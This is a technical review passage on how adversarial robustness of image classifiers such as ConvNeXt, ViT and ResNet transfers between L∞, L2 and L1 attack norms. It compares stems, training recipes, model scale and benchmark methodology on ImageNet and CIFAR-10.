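| Network | Stem | Clean | L∞ = 4/255 | L2 = 2 | L1 = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Patch | 64.0 | 37.1 | 28.9 | 8.8 |
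| | Convolutional | 64.2 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 18.6 |
| Isotropic ConvNeXt-S | Patch | 60.5 | 31.7 | 20.8 | 4.0 |
| | Convolutional | 62.1 | 33.5 | 40.0 | 23.8 |
| ViT-S | Patch | 61.5 | 31.8 | 35.5 | 15.1 |
| | Convolutional | 62.8 | 34.4 | 39.2 | 20.4 |

The convolutional stem raises ConvNeXt-T's accuracy by half a point in L∞, 11.3 points in L2 and 9.8 in L1, so testing only in L∞ would show little reason to change the stem. The isotropic network gains even more, while ViT-S gains less. With convolutional stems, all three networks are within a point of each other in L2, although their L∞ accuracies differ by up to 4.1 points.

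### Pre-training and heavy augmentation

Singh and colleagues improved the training in three steps. First, they started adversarial training from a network already trained to classify clean ImageNet images. Next, they added heavy augmentation, which randomly distorts training images, blends pairs of them, pastes parts of one into another and erases rectangles. Without pre-training, a ConvNeXt failed to train on these images. Finally, they extended adversarial training from 50 to 300 epochs. Each cell below gives accuracy against L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, in that order.

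| Training | ConvNeXt-T, patch | ConvNeXt-T, convolutional | ViT-S, patch | ViT-S, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 37.1 / 28.9 / 8.8 | 37.6 / 40.2 / 18.6 | 31.8 / 35.5 / 15.1 | 34.4 / 39.2 / 20.4 |
| + pre-training | 41.6 / 42.4 / 18.9 | 42.2 / 42.4 / 19.7 | 39.1 / 34.5 / 12.6 | 44.3 / 47.1 / 23.2 |
| + heavy augmentation | 46.5 / 38.1 / 14.9 | 47.5 / 47.8 / 24.6 | 39.2 / 37.3 / 16.2 | 44.0 / 47.1 / 25.9 |
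| + 300 epochs | 48.6 / 38.0 / 14.9 | 49.5 / 48.4 / 24.5 | 44.0 / 37.5 / 15.1 | 48.1 / 50.4 / 26.7 |

In ConvNeXt-T, pre-training removes almost all of the convolutional stem's advantage. The patch-stem network gains 13.5 points in L2 and 10.1 in L1, which leaves the two versions level in L2 and less than a point apart in L1. Heavy augmentation widens the gap again. It raises the patch-stem network's L∞ accuracy by 4.9 points but lowers its L2 accuracy by 4.3 and its L1 accuracy by 4.0. With the convolutional stem, the same augmentation adds about five points in every norm. The stem's benefit therefore depends heavily on the training recipe, and figures from basic training alone would be misleading.

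The patch-stem ViT-S shows a similar split one step earlier, gaining 7.3 points in L∞ from pre-training but losing 1.0 in L2 and 2.5 in L1. Longer training mostly helps in L∞, where it adds 2.0 to 4.8 points. Only the convolutional ViT-S gains more than a point in L2, and no network gains more than a point in L1.

A ConvNeXt-T from another group also suggests that the training recipe matters. Debenedetti and colleagues trained the standard version for 110 epochs with much lighter augmentation. In Singh's tests, its robust accuracy was 44.4% in L∞, 45.3% in L2 and 21.8% in L1. That is 4.2 points lower in L∞ than Singh's own patch-stem network after 300 epochs, but 7.3 points higher in L2 and 6.9 higher in L1. The recipes also differ in length and number of attack steps, so augmentation may not explain the whole difference.

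### Why would the stem matter?

Singh and colleagues leave open why the convolutional stem helps so much in L2 and L1. A plausible explanation is that neighbouring filter positions overlap. *Robust Principles* (2023) finds that a convolutional stem makes a ResNet-50 more robust than a patch stem does. A stem of 4 × 4 patches becomes steadily more robust as the patches overlap more, until it nearly matches the convolutional stem.

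But those gains are in accuracy under L∞ PGD, whereas the puzzle in ConvNeXt-T is that L2 and L1 accuracy rise while L∞ accuracy hardly moves. Singh and colleagues tested overlap more directly by enlarging ConvNeXt-T's 4 × 4 filters to 7 × 7 while still moving them four pixels at a time, so that neighbouring positions overlap. L1 accuracy rose from 14.9% to 17.6%, but L2 accuracy rose only from 38.1% to 38.4%, so overlap alone doesn't seem to improve L2 accuracy much.

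Filter size looks more promising at first. The next table shows ConvNeXt-T with a two-stage stem and first-stage filters of different sizes.

| First filters | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 47.6 | 38.8 | 18.7 |
| 5 × 5 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 21.2 |
| 3 × 3 | 46.2 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

Two results give reason to doubt that small filters are the cause. First, these stems started from random weights on an otherwise pre-trained network, and when Singh and colleagues pre-trained the 5 × 5 and 3 × 3 versions properly, the difference between them became negligible. Second, large filters also worked well in ViT-S. Replacing its patch stem with one that begins with two stages of 7 × 7 filters, each moving four pixels at a time, doubled L1 accuracy from 16.5% to 33.2%, raised L2 accuracy from 37.4% to 45.8%, and left L∞ accuracy almost unchanged (39.2% to 39.3%).

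The effect also weakens in larger networks. After 50 epochs of adversarial training, the convolutional stem adds 7.0 points in L2 and 6.1 in L1 to the medium-sized ConvNeXt-S, but only 1.5 and 1.1 to the large ConvNeXt-B. In the medium and large transformers, it raises L2 accuracy by 1.5 and 2.2 points but lowers L1 accuracy by 1.1 and 1.9. These L1 losses are small, and the 1.1-point loss could be sampling error, but they don't fit the general claim that the stem improves robustness in unseen norms. None of the candidate explanations covers the larger networks.

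### Transformers against convolutional networks

The two families differ most clearly in the large networks. Singh and colleagues trained a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B, both with convolutional stems, for 250 epochs. The ViT-B is slightly less robust than the ConvNeXt-B in L∞ (54.7% against 56.1%) but much more robust in L2 (56.3% against 49.1%) and L1 (32.1% against 23.3%).

Good transfer doesn't require attention, though. The isotropic ConvNeXt-S with a convolutional stem has no attention layers, yet after 300 epochs it reaches 49.2% in L2 and 27.9% in L1, close to the 50.4% and 26.7% of the matching ViT-S. Both networks hold the resolution constant after the stem, while an ordinary ConvNeXt keeps reducing it. This shared property might matter more than attention, but nobody has tested its effect separately.

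Only the older ResNets transfer very poorly. A ResNet-101 with 41.0% robust accuracy in L∞ has 25.6% in L2 and 6.6% in L1. XCiT-S12, a small transformer from Debenedetti and colleagues, has nearly the same L∞ accuracy (41.8%) but reaches 46.2% in L2 and 22.7% in L1.

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) reports on 40 pre-trained networks fine-tuned in L∞ at 4/255 on six small datasets, including flowers, aircraft and satellite images, and tested at the same three budgets as Singh's. A convolutional network came first on every dataset, and a ConvNeXt-B was the best overall.

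This is weaker evidence against transformers than it sounds. The ranking combines clean accuracy, accuracy in the three norms and accuracy under ordinary corruptions such as blur, so a ConvNeXt could rank first overall and still have lower L1 accuracy than a transformer. The evaluation is probably also weaker than full AutoAttack. The appendix describes cycling through the available perturbations from one test image to the next, which suggests that each image was tested against only one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

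In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, clean accuracy had a weaker rank correlation with L1 accuracy than with any other robustness measure, so it is a particularly poor guide to a network's L1 robustness. The average correlation between the five measures was 0.82 among attention-based networks and 0.74 among convolutional ones, so a convolutional network's rank in one norm is a somewhat weaker predictor of its rank in another.

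### Three L1 budgets, three conclusions

On ImageNet, the L1 robustness gained from L∞ training depends greatly on the L1 budget used in testing. Singh and colleagues use a budget of 75, which lets an attacker turn 25 of the 50,176 pixels from black to white. Croce and Hein use 255, which is enough for 85 pixels. For an L1 budget of 255 and an L∞ budget of 4/255, the convex-hull formula for linear classifiers gives an L2 radius of 2, which is also Croce and Hein's L2 budget.

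In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) attacked XCiT-S12 with a much smaller L1 budget of 20. L1-APGD fooled the model on 20.8% of the 731 images (out of 1,000) that the model had classified correctly, which leaves about 57.9% accuracy. The ResNet-50 in this table is the one from Bai and colleagues.

| L1 budget | ResNet-50, L∞-trained | XCiT-S12, L∞-trained |
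|---|---|---|
| 20 | – | 57.9 |
| 75 | 3.9 | 22.7 |
| 255 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

The rows come from different studies with different test images and somewhat different attacks, but the differences between budgets are far too large to be explained by this. At a budget of 255, L∞ training seems to give almost no L1 robustness in either network. At 75, the transformer has nearly six times the ResNet's accuracy, and at 20 it classifies most images correctly. Testing only at the largest budget would hide almost all of the effect of architecture.

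Shirian and colleagues also limited how far the L1 attack could move any single value. On an undefended ResNet-50, the attack kept 95% of its successes even with a limit of 4/255. On the L∞-trained XCiT-S12, it kept less than 95% even with a limit of 64/255. This is expected, because L∞ training at 4/255 covers every perturbation that moves each value by 4/255 or less, so an L1 attacker has to concentrate its budget on fewer values. The older SLIDE attack fooled XCiT-S12 on only 6.0% of the images at the same L1 budget, so a weak attack would again have made the transfer look much better.

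### L2 training on full ImageNet

Croce and Hein also tested ResNet-50s that Engstrom and colleagues released in 2019 for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The L2-trained ImageNet network had a training budget of 3. The test budgets were 4/255, 2 and 255 on ImageNet and the usual 8/255, 0.5 and 12 on CIFAR-10. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Training norm | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
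| ImageNet | L∞ | 29.8 | 17.7 | 0.0 |
| | L2 | 25.0 | 40.5 | 14.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ | 50.9 | 59.4 | 5.0 |
| | L2 | 29.7 | 70.3 | 27.0 |

For the ImageNet ResNet-50, L2 training is clearly the better choice unless only L∞ robustness matters. Compared with L∞ training, it lowers L∞ robust accuracy by 4.8 points and clean accuracy by 4.2, but raises robust accuracy by 22.8 points in L2 and 14.0 in L1. Kang and colleagues had already found L2 training "weakly better" on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

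Surprisingly, robustness transfers better from L2 to L∞ on ImageNet, the reverse of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained network reaches 84% of the L2-trained network's L2 accuracy, while the L2-trained network reaches 58% of the L∞-trained network's L∞ accuracy. On ImageNet, the corresponding figures are 44% and 84%. Differences in budgets, image size and architecture could each contribute to the reversal.

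An L2 ball of radius 3 in ImageNet's 150,528 dimensions contains an L∞ ball of radius about 2/255, which is half the L∞ test budget. On CIFAR-10, that fraction is 29%. L2 training therefore covers more of the L∞ threat model on ImageNet, which probably helps explain the rise from 58% to 84%.

The size of the L2 test budget relative to the L∞ budget doesn't explain why L∞ training gives so little L2 robustness on ImageNet. The longest perturbation within the L∞ budget has an L2 length of 6.1 on ImageNet and 1.74 on CIFAR-10. The L2 test budgets are 33% and 29% of those lengths, so the L2 attacker is, in relative terms, only slightly stronger on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10.

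An ImageNet input has 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image. For a linear classifier with equal weights, an L∞ distance of 4/255 implies an L2 distance of 2 only if it spreads its weight over about 16,300 values. The CIFAR-10 budgets require only 254. If L∞ training makes a network rely on no more values in a large image than in a small one, L2 robustness will suffer at high resolution.

The evidence for this is poor. Singh and colleagues tested their L∞-trained networks at resolutions from 192 to 384 pixels per side and raised the L2 budget in proportion to the side length, which keeps the average change per value constant. The L2 accuracy of the convolutional-stem networks was very stable, even at resolutions much higher than the 224 pixels used in training. The test is limited because all the networks were trained at that one resolution, but it gives no sign that larger images are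 a problem in themselves.

**Architecture.** L∞-trained transformers do far better than the ResNet-50 at the same image size and perturbation budgets. In Croce and Hein's tests, XCiT-S has 45.3% robust accuracy in L2, and DeiT-S, which has the same architecture as ViT-S, has 40.1%. That is about what the ResNet-50 gets from L2 training itself.

Neither transformer has a fully L2-trained counterpart, but Croce and Hein fine-tuned each in L2 for one epoch, which raised L2 accuracy to 46.1% for DeiT-S and 51.4% for XCiT-S. L∞ training alone achieves 87% and 88% of those accuracies, similar to the share on CIFAR-10. Full L2 training would probably raise L2 accuracy further and so lower these shares. But even if it raised L2 accuracy to the level of the transformers' clean accuracy, the shares would be 60% and 62%, well above the ResNet-50's 44%.

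Architecture is therefore the best supported of the three explanations for the weak transfer from L∞ to L2. The problem can't be common to all ResNets, though, because a ResNet-50 transfers well on CIFAR-10. The stem may explain the difference. The standard ImageNet ResNet-50 begins with 7 × 7 filters that halve the resolution, followed by pooling that halves it again, while CIFAR-10 versions usually begin with 3 × 3 filters at full resolution. Running L2 and L1 attacks on L∞-trained ImageNet ResNet-50s that differ only in their stems would test this guess.

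The ResNet-50 can be much more robust in L2 than L∞ training makes it. Croce and Hein fine-tuned the L∞-trained network for one epoch on a mixture of L∞ and L1 attacks. Its L2 accuracy rose from 17.7% to 41.1% and its L1 accuracy from zero to 24.0%, while its L∞ accuracy fell by only 2.5 points. The same fine-tuning raised L2 accuracy to 46.1% for DeiT-S and 51.3% for XCiT-S, so their leads over the ResNet-50 shrank from 22 and 28 points to 5 and 10. Architecture seems to matter most when networks are trained against only one norm.

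The training norm also matters for transformers at large L1 budgets. One epoch of L2 fine-tuning raised accuracy at an L1 budget of 255 from 3.1% to 9.6% for DeiT-S and from 2.7% to 9.5% for XCiT-S. One epoch of L1 fine-tuning raised it to 30.1% and 33.9%, respectively. L1 fine-tuning lowered L∞ accuracy by 11.7 and 16.5 points but raised L2 accuracy by 2.8 and 1.8 points.

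## Does more robustness in the training norm bring more elsewhere?

Since 2017, larger networks, more data and better training recipes have made L∞-trained networks much more accurate under L∞ attacks. If their accuracy under L2 and L1 attacks rises at the same rate, L∞ training alone might eventually give good robustness even in norms where transfer is now weak. Comparing weaker and stronger networks trained in the same norm would test this.

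### Released CIFAR-10 networks

Croce and Hein tested eight previously released CIFAR-10 networks, five trained in L∞ and three in L2, before any fine-tuning. In a name such as WideResNet-70-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to an ordinary ResNet. Carmon and colleagues trained one of the two WideResNet-28-10s, and Gowal and colleagues trained the other WideResNets. The figures are accuracies in per cent on 1,000 images, at the usual budgets.

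| Network | Training norm | Extra images | L∞ = 8/255 | L2 = 0.5 | L1 = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | L∞ | No | 50.9 | 59.4 | 5.0 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | L∞ | No | 56.6 | 63.7 | 8.5 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Carmon) | L∞ | Yes | 59.1 | 65.7 | 8.0 |
| WideResNet-28-10 (Gowal) | L∞ | Yes | 62.9 | 67.2 | 10.8 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L∞ | Yes | 65.6 | 66.9 | 8.1 |
| ResNet-50 | L2 | No | 29.7 | 70.3 | 27.0 |
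| ResNet-50 | L2 | Yes | 37.7 | 73.4 | 31.2 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | L2 | Yes | 43.1 | 81.7 | 34.6 |

The L∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 has higher robust accuracy than the L∞-trained ResNet-50, by 14.7 percentage points in L∞, 7.5 in L2 and 3.1 in L1. The L1 figures have standard errors of up to one percentage point, so the ranking of the four WideResNets in L1 is uncertain. All four score far below the 60.3% that a small L1-trained ResNet-18 reaches in L1.

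Transfer doesn't improve when measured relative to a reference network trained for the target norm. The L∞-trained WideResNet-70-16 reaches 82% of the L2 accuracy of its L2-trained counterpart, compared with 84% for the two ResNet-50s trained without extra images. Its L1 accuracy is 12% of what the same network reached after L1 fine-tuning, almost the same share as the 11% for Croce and Hein's PreAct ResNet-18.

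Extra training data may improve robustness in more norms than extra network size does. Gowal's two networks with extra images differ mainly in size, and the larger one gains 2.7 points in L∞ but loses 0.3 in L2 and 2.7 in L1. Gowal's WideResNet-28-10, trained with extra images, beats the larger WideResNet-34-20, trained without them, by 6.3 points in L∞, 3.5 in L2 and 2.3 in L1. However, there is only one comparison of each kind, and the L1 differences are close to sampling error.

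The L2-trained networks improve more evenly. The WideResNet-70-16 scores 11.4 points higher in L2 than the ResNet-50 trained without extra images, 13.4 points higher in L∞ and 7.6 points higher in L1. The gain may be larger in L∞ than in the training norm because an L2 budget of 0.5 is fairly mild. The ResNet-50 already resisted attacks of that size on 70% of images, which left less room to improve.

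L∞-trained networks that are more robust in L∞ also become more robust in L1, but only after training on L1 attacks. When Croce and Hein fine-tuned the five L∞-trained networks on both L∞ and L1 attacks, the networks' L1 accuracies ranged from 49.2% to 58.3%, in the same order as their original L∞ accuracies.

### Scaling up on ImageNet

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) report a much more encouraging result in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained vision transformers with up to a billion weights on as many as 1.3 billion images, using only L∞ attacks. Their largest network, ViT-g, beat the previous best robust accuracies on ImageNet by 11.4 points in L∞, 14.2 in L2 and 12.9 in L1. For L2 and L1, they compared it only with other L∞-trained networks.

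Their method, AdvXL, makes training at this scale feasible by doing most of it on small images with weak attacks. A short second stage uses full-size images and stronger attacks. In a trial with the smaller ViT-B, shrinking the first-stage images from 224 to 112 pixels per side cut computation by three quarters and lowered accuracy under L∞ PGD by only 2.0 points. Most of the images come from the web with captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to its caption, using a text model whose weights stay fixed. Wang and colleagues mainly used L∞ accuracy to choose between designs, so they did not tune the method for L2 or L1.

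The paper's repository lists the accuracies of the two largest networks. Wang and colleagues ran AutoAttack with the same budgets as Singh and colleagues, whose networks with convolutional stems are a useful comparison. All the networks below were trained only against L∞ attacks.

| Network | Study | L∞ = 4/255 | L2 = 2 | L1 = 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | Singh and colleagues | 49.5 | 48.4 | 24.5 |
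| ConvNeXt-B | Singh and colleagues | 56.1 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| ViT-S | Singh and colleagues | 48.1 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| ViT-B | Singh and colleagues | 54.7 | 56.3 | 32.1 |
| ViT-H | Wang and colleagues | 69.8 | 69.8 | 46.0 |
| ViT-g | Wang and colleagues | 71.0 | 70.4 | 46.7 |

The reported gains imply previous records of 59.6% in L∞, 56.2% in L2 and 33.8% in L1, but these may come from different networks. Compared with a single network, Singh's ViT-B, ViT-g gains 16.3 points in L∞, 14.1 in L2 and 14.6 in L1. Accuracy in both L2 and L1 therefore rises by about 0.9 points for each point gained in L∞. Between the weakest and strongest L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks, it rose by 0.5 points in L2 and 0.2 in L1 for each point gained in L∞.

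### Why ImageNet looks different

Part of the difference in L1 comes from the budget. Changing every input value by the full L∞ budget gives a perturbation with an L1 norm of 96.4 on CIFAR-10 and about 2,361 on ImageNet at 224 pixels per side. The L1 test budgets of 12 and 75 are 12% and 3% of these norms, so the L1 attack is about four times weaker on ImageNet relative to the L∞ budget.

Croce and Hein's ImageNet budget of 255 is 11% of the corner size, close to the CIFAR-10 proportion. At that budget, their four L∞-trained ImageNet networks had L1 accuracies of at most 3.1%, even lower than on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues tested L1 only at a budget of 75, so ViT-g's 46.7% could also fall sharply at 255.

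The budget can't explain everything, though, because Singh's networks all faced the same L1 attack. From ViT-S to ViT-B, accuracy rises by 6.6 points in L∞, 5.9 in L2 and 5.4 in L1. From ConvNeXt-T to ConvNeXt-B, it rises by 6.6 points in L∞ but only 0.7 in L2, and falls by 1.2 in L1. Like the largest WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the larger ConvNeXt gains almost entirely in the training norm. These results suggest that L∞ gains carry over to other norms more in transformers than in convolutional networks, but there is only one pair of models in each family.

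The effect of data is harder to judge because ViT-g is much larger than ViT-B and also had about a thousand times as many different training images. ViT-H and ViT-g had the same training data, and the larger ViT-g scores 1.2 points higher in L∞, 0.6 in L2 and 0.7 in L1.

Image size may also inflate the AdvXL networks' L2 and L1 scores. Both networks finished training on images of 336 pixels per side, while Singh's used 224. If Wang and colleagues also tested at 336, their L2 and L1 attacks spread the same budgets over 2.25 times as many values. Keeping the average change per value constant would require budgets of 3 in L2 and about 169 in L1. An L∞ budget applies to each value separately, so it would need no adjustment. Testing ViT-B and ViT-g at the same resolution would show how much this matters.

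### When L∞ gains cost L2 robustness

In *Generalist++*, Wang and colleagues write that improving L∞ robustness typically reduces L2 robustness. That seems to contradict both tables, in which L2 accuracy mostly rises with L∞ accuracy.

The two claims concern different ways of gaining L∞ robustness. Training a given network harder against L∞ attacks can make it more robust in L∞, but often makes it less robust in L2, as happened when Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ training budget above 4/255. Fine-tuning the L2-trained WideResNet-70-16 in L∞ also lowered its L2 accuracy. The released L∞-trained networks in the CIFAR-10 table share one training budget, and the more robust ones have better architectures, data or recipes to thank. These improvements also tend to increase L2 robustness, and on ImageNet a better stem can help more in L2 and L1 than in L∞.

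L∞ accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether L2 accuracy has risen or fallen, but it is a reasonable guide when comparing networks with the same training budget.

### Correlation across hundreds of networks

The largest study of this question, *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), tested 706 adversarially trained networks on altered images and against attacks not used in training. It found that robustness under training conditions predicts robustness under many of these shifts almost linearly.

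Only two of the six unseen attacks use Lp norms. One has the training norm with a larger budget, and the other has a different norm:

| Networks | Larger budget in the training norm | Different norm | Average drop over all six attacks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | L∞ = 12/255 | L2 = 0.5 | 18 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained | L2 = 1 | L∞ = 8/255 | 42 |
| ImageNet, L∞-trained | L∞ = 8/255 | L2 = 1 | 22 |

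The other four attacks shift colours, move pixels or limit the perturbation with a learned measure of visual similarity. Li and colleagues found that Lp robustness correlates poorly with robustness to these attacks, so the strong correlation doesn't extend to all unseen attacks.

The drops can't be compared fairly across datasets or training norms, because the tests differ in difficulty. The L2-trained CIFAR-10 networks are tested at double their training budget in L2 and at the full usual budget in L∞, where L2 training transfers weakly. The L∞-trained ones are tested at only 1.5 times their training budget in L∞, and against an L2 attack that such networks resist fairly well. On ImageNet, the L2 budget is half the one in Singh's tests.

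A strong correlation with robustness to the larger-budget attack would also be unsurprising. If a network classifies an image correctly under every L∞ perturbation up to 12/255, it also does so under every one up to 8/255, so a network that does well at the larger budget must also do well at the smaller one. The L2 test is more informative, but the benchmark doesn't measure L1 robustness.

Even where the trend holds, networks gain less robustness to unseen attacks than in the training norm. The top L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network in the published ranking has 70.7% accuracy against L∞ attacks and averages 35.8% over the six unseen attacks. The bottom network shown, a PreAct ResNet-18, has 43.3% against L∞ attacks and averages 24.8% over the unseen ones. The two networks differ by 27.4 points in L∞ but by only 11.0 points on unseen attacks.

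One exception is a WideResNet-34-20 with 53.8% accuracy against L∞ attacks, which averages 46.2% over the unseen attacks, ten points more than the top network. Li and colleagues consider its training method promising, but an outlier this large should first be tested with other attacks, because the same result also appears when an attack fails to find adversarial examples that exist.

The choice of networks also affects how much a correlation means. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier analysis used 39 networks, all ResNets or WideResNets, and argue that a linear relationship in such a narrow group is neither surprising nor reliable. That analysis came from the RobustBench leaderboard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe the leaderboard as covering L∞, L2 and common corruptions such as blur, but not L1, so a researcher who picks a network by its rank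 there has no L1 results to go on.

### High correlation, low L1 accuracy

A correlation coefficient measures how closely points follow a straight line. It doesn't depend on how high the line is or, as long as it rises, how steep. Suppose five networks have the following accuracies in per cent:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 |
| L1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

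The correlation between L∞ and L1 accuracy is exactly 1, but L1 accuracy rises by only one point for every five-point gain in L∞ accuracy. The best network still misclassifies 92% of images under L1 attack. Extrapolating the linear trend to 100% L∞ accuracy would give only 14% L1 accuracy.

The five L∞-trained CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested are similar to this example. The correlation between their L∞ and L2 accuracies is 0.95, and each extra point in L∞ is associated with about half a point in L2. For L∞ and L1, the correlation is 0.74, and each extra point in L∞ is associated with about a quarter of a point in L1. Five networks are too few to rule out chance for the L1 correlation. Even if the trend is real, extending the line to 100% L∞ accuracy gives 19% in L1, less than a third of what the small L1-trained ResNet-18 achieves.

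Adding that single L1-trained network, which has robust accuracies of 22.0% in L∞ and 60.3% in L1, changes the correlation between L∞ and L1 robustness from 0.74 to −0.92. Among L∞-trained networks, more L∞ robustness goes with slightly more L1 robustness, but across networks trained in different norms, high L∞ robustness mostly indicates that a network was not trained on L1 attacks. Studies should therefore calculate correlations separately for each training norm and report the fitted line or the accuracies alongside them.

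The same caution applies to *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, which does test L1. It covers 1,440 L∞-trained networks, one for each combination of its 40 pre-trained networks, six datasets, two training losses and three fine-tuning procedures. The rank correlations between its measures are high, so the networks rank in roughly the same order on each test, but every network could still have low L1 accuracy.

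The guide's results on scale are less optimistic than AdvXL's. Starting from an adversarially pre-trained network was clearly best when fine-tuning was limited, but larger architectures benefited less from it. AdvXL also uses adversarial pre-training, and it did very well with a billion weights. The guide's networks have at most 90 million weights, and its adversarially pre-trained ones learned from ImageNet's 1.3 million images, about a thousandth of what AdvXL used. Larger networks may need much more data to benefit much from adversarial pre-training, although the two studies also differ in their target datasets.

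The dataset can matter even more than scale, since on MNIST even strong L∞ robustness brought almost nothing in L2 or L1.

### Average and worst-norm accuracy

Some benchmarks combine several attacks into one average or worst-case score. *Auto-ART* describes an earlier one, MultiRobustBench (2023), which tested 16 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. In the worst case, every network did worse than random guessing. This is little evidence about transfer at ordinary attack strengths, because a single very strong attack is enough to produce the result if the worst case covers all 180 settings. An attacker can also push accuracy below chance by steering the network away from the right answer.

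*Auto-ART* tests ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench's L∞ leaderboard. Their average accuracy across norms is 12.3 points below their L∞ accuracy, and their accuracy in the worst norm is 23.5 points below it. The L∞-trained networks are weakest in L1. These figures greatly understate that weakness.

The only L1 attack is EAD, which greatly overestimates the L1 accuracy of L∞-trained networks. Its budgets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 are all below the usual 12. The L2 attacks, with budgets from 0.1 to 2, are Carlini and Wagner's and DeepFool, an older attack that looks for the nearest decision boundary. The paper doesn't explain how it combines the results at different budgets, so its averages have no clear threat model.

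One of the ten networks appears to be Gowal's L∞-trained WideResNet-70-16, so a direct check is possible. Croce and Hein measured 65.6% accuracy in L∞ and 8.1% in L1 for that network, a drop of 57.5 points. The ten networks average 63.6% in L∞, so a drop of 23.5 points would leave 40.1% in the worst norm, about five times the WideResNet's measured L1 accuracy.

*Auto-ART* also describes the 23.5 points inconsistently. The main text gives it as the average drop from L∞ accuracy to worst-norm accuracy. The abstract gives it as the gap between average and worst-norm accuracy, which the main text puts at 11.2 points, and a figure caption gives it as the drop for a single network. The finding that L1 is the weakest norm agrees with better-controlled tests, but the size of the drop is not a reliable estimate of transfer.
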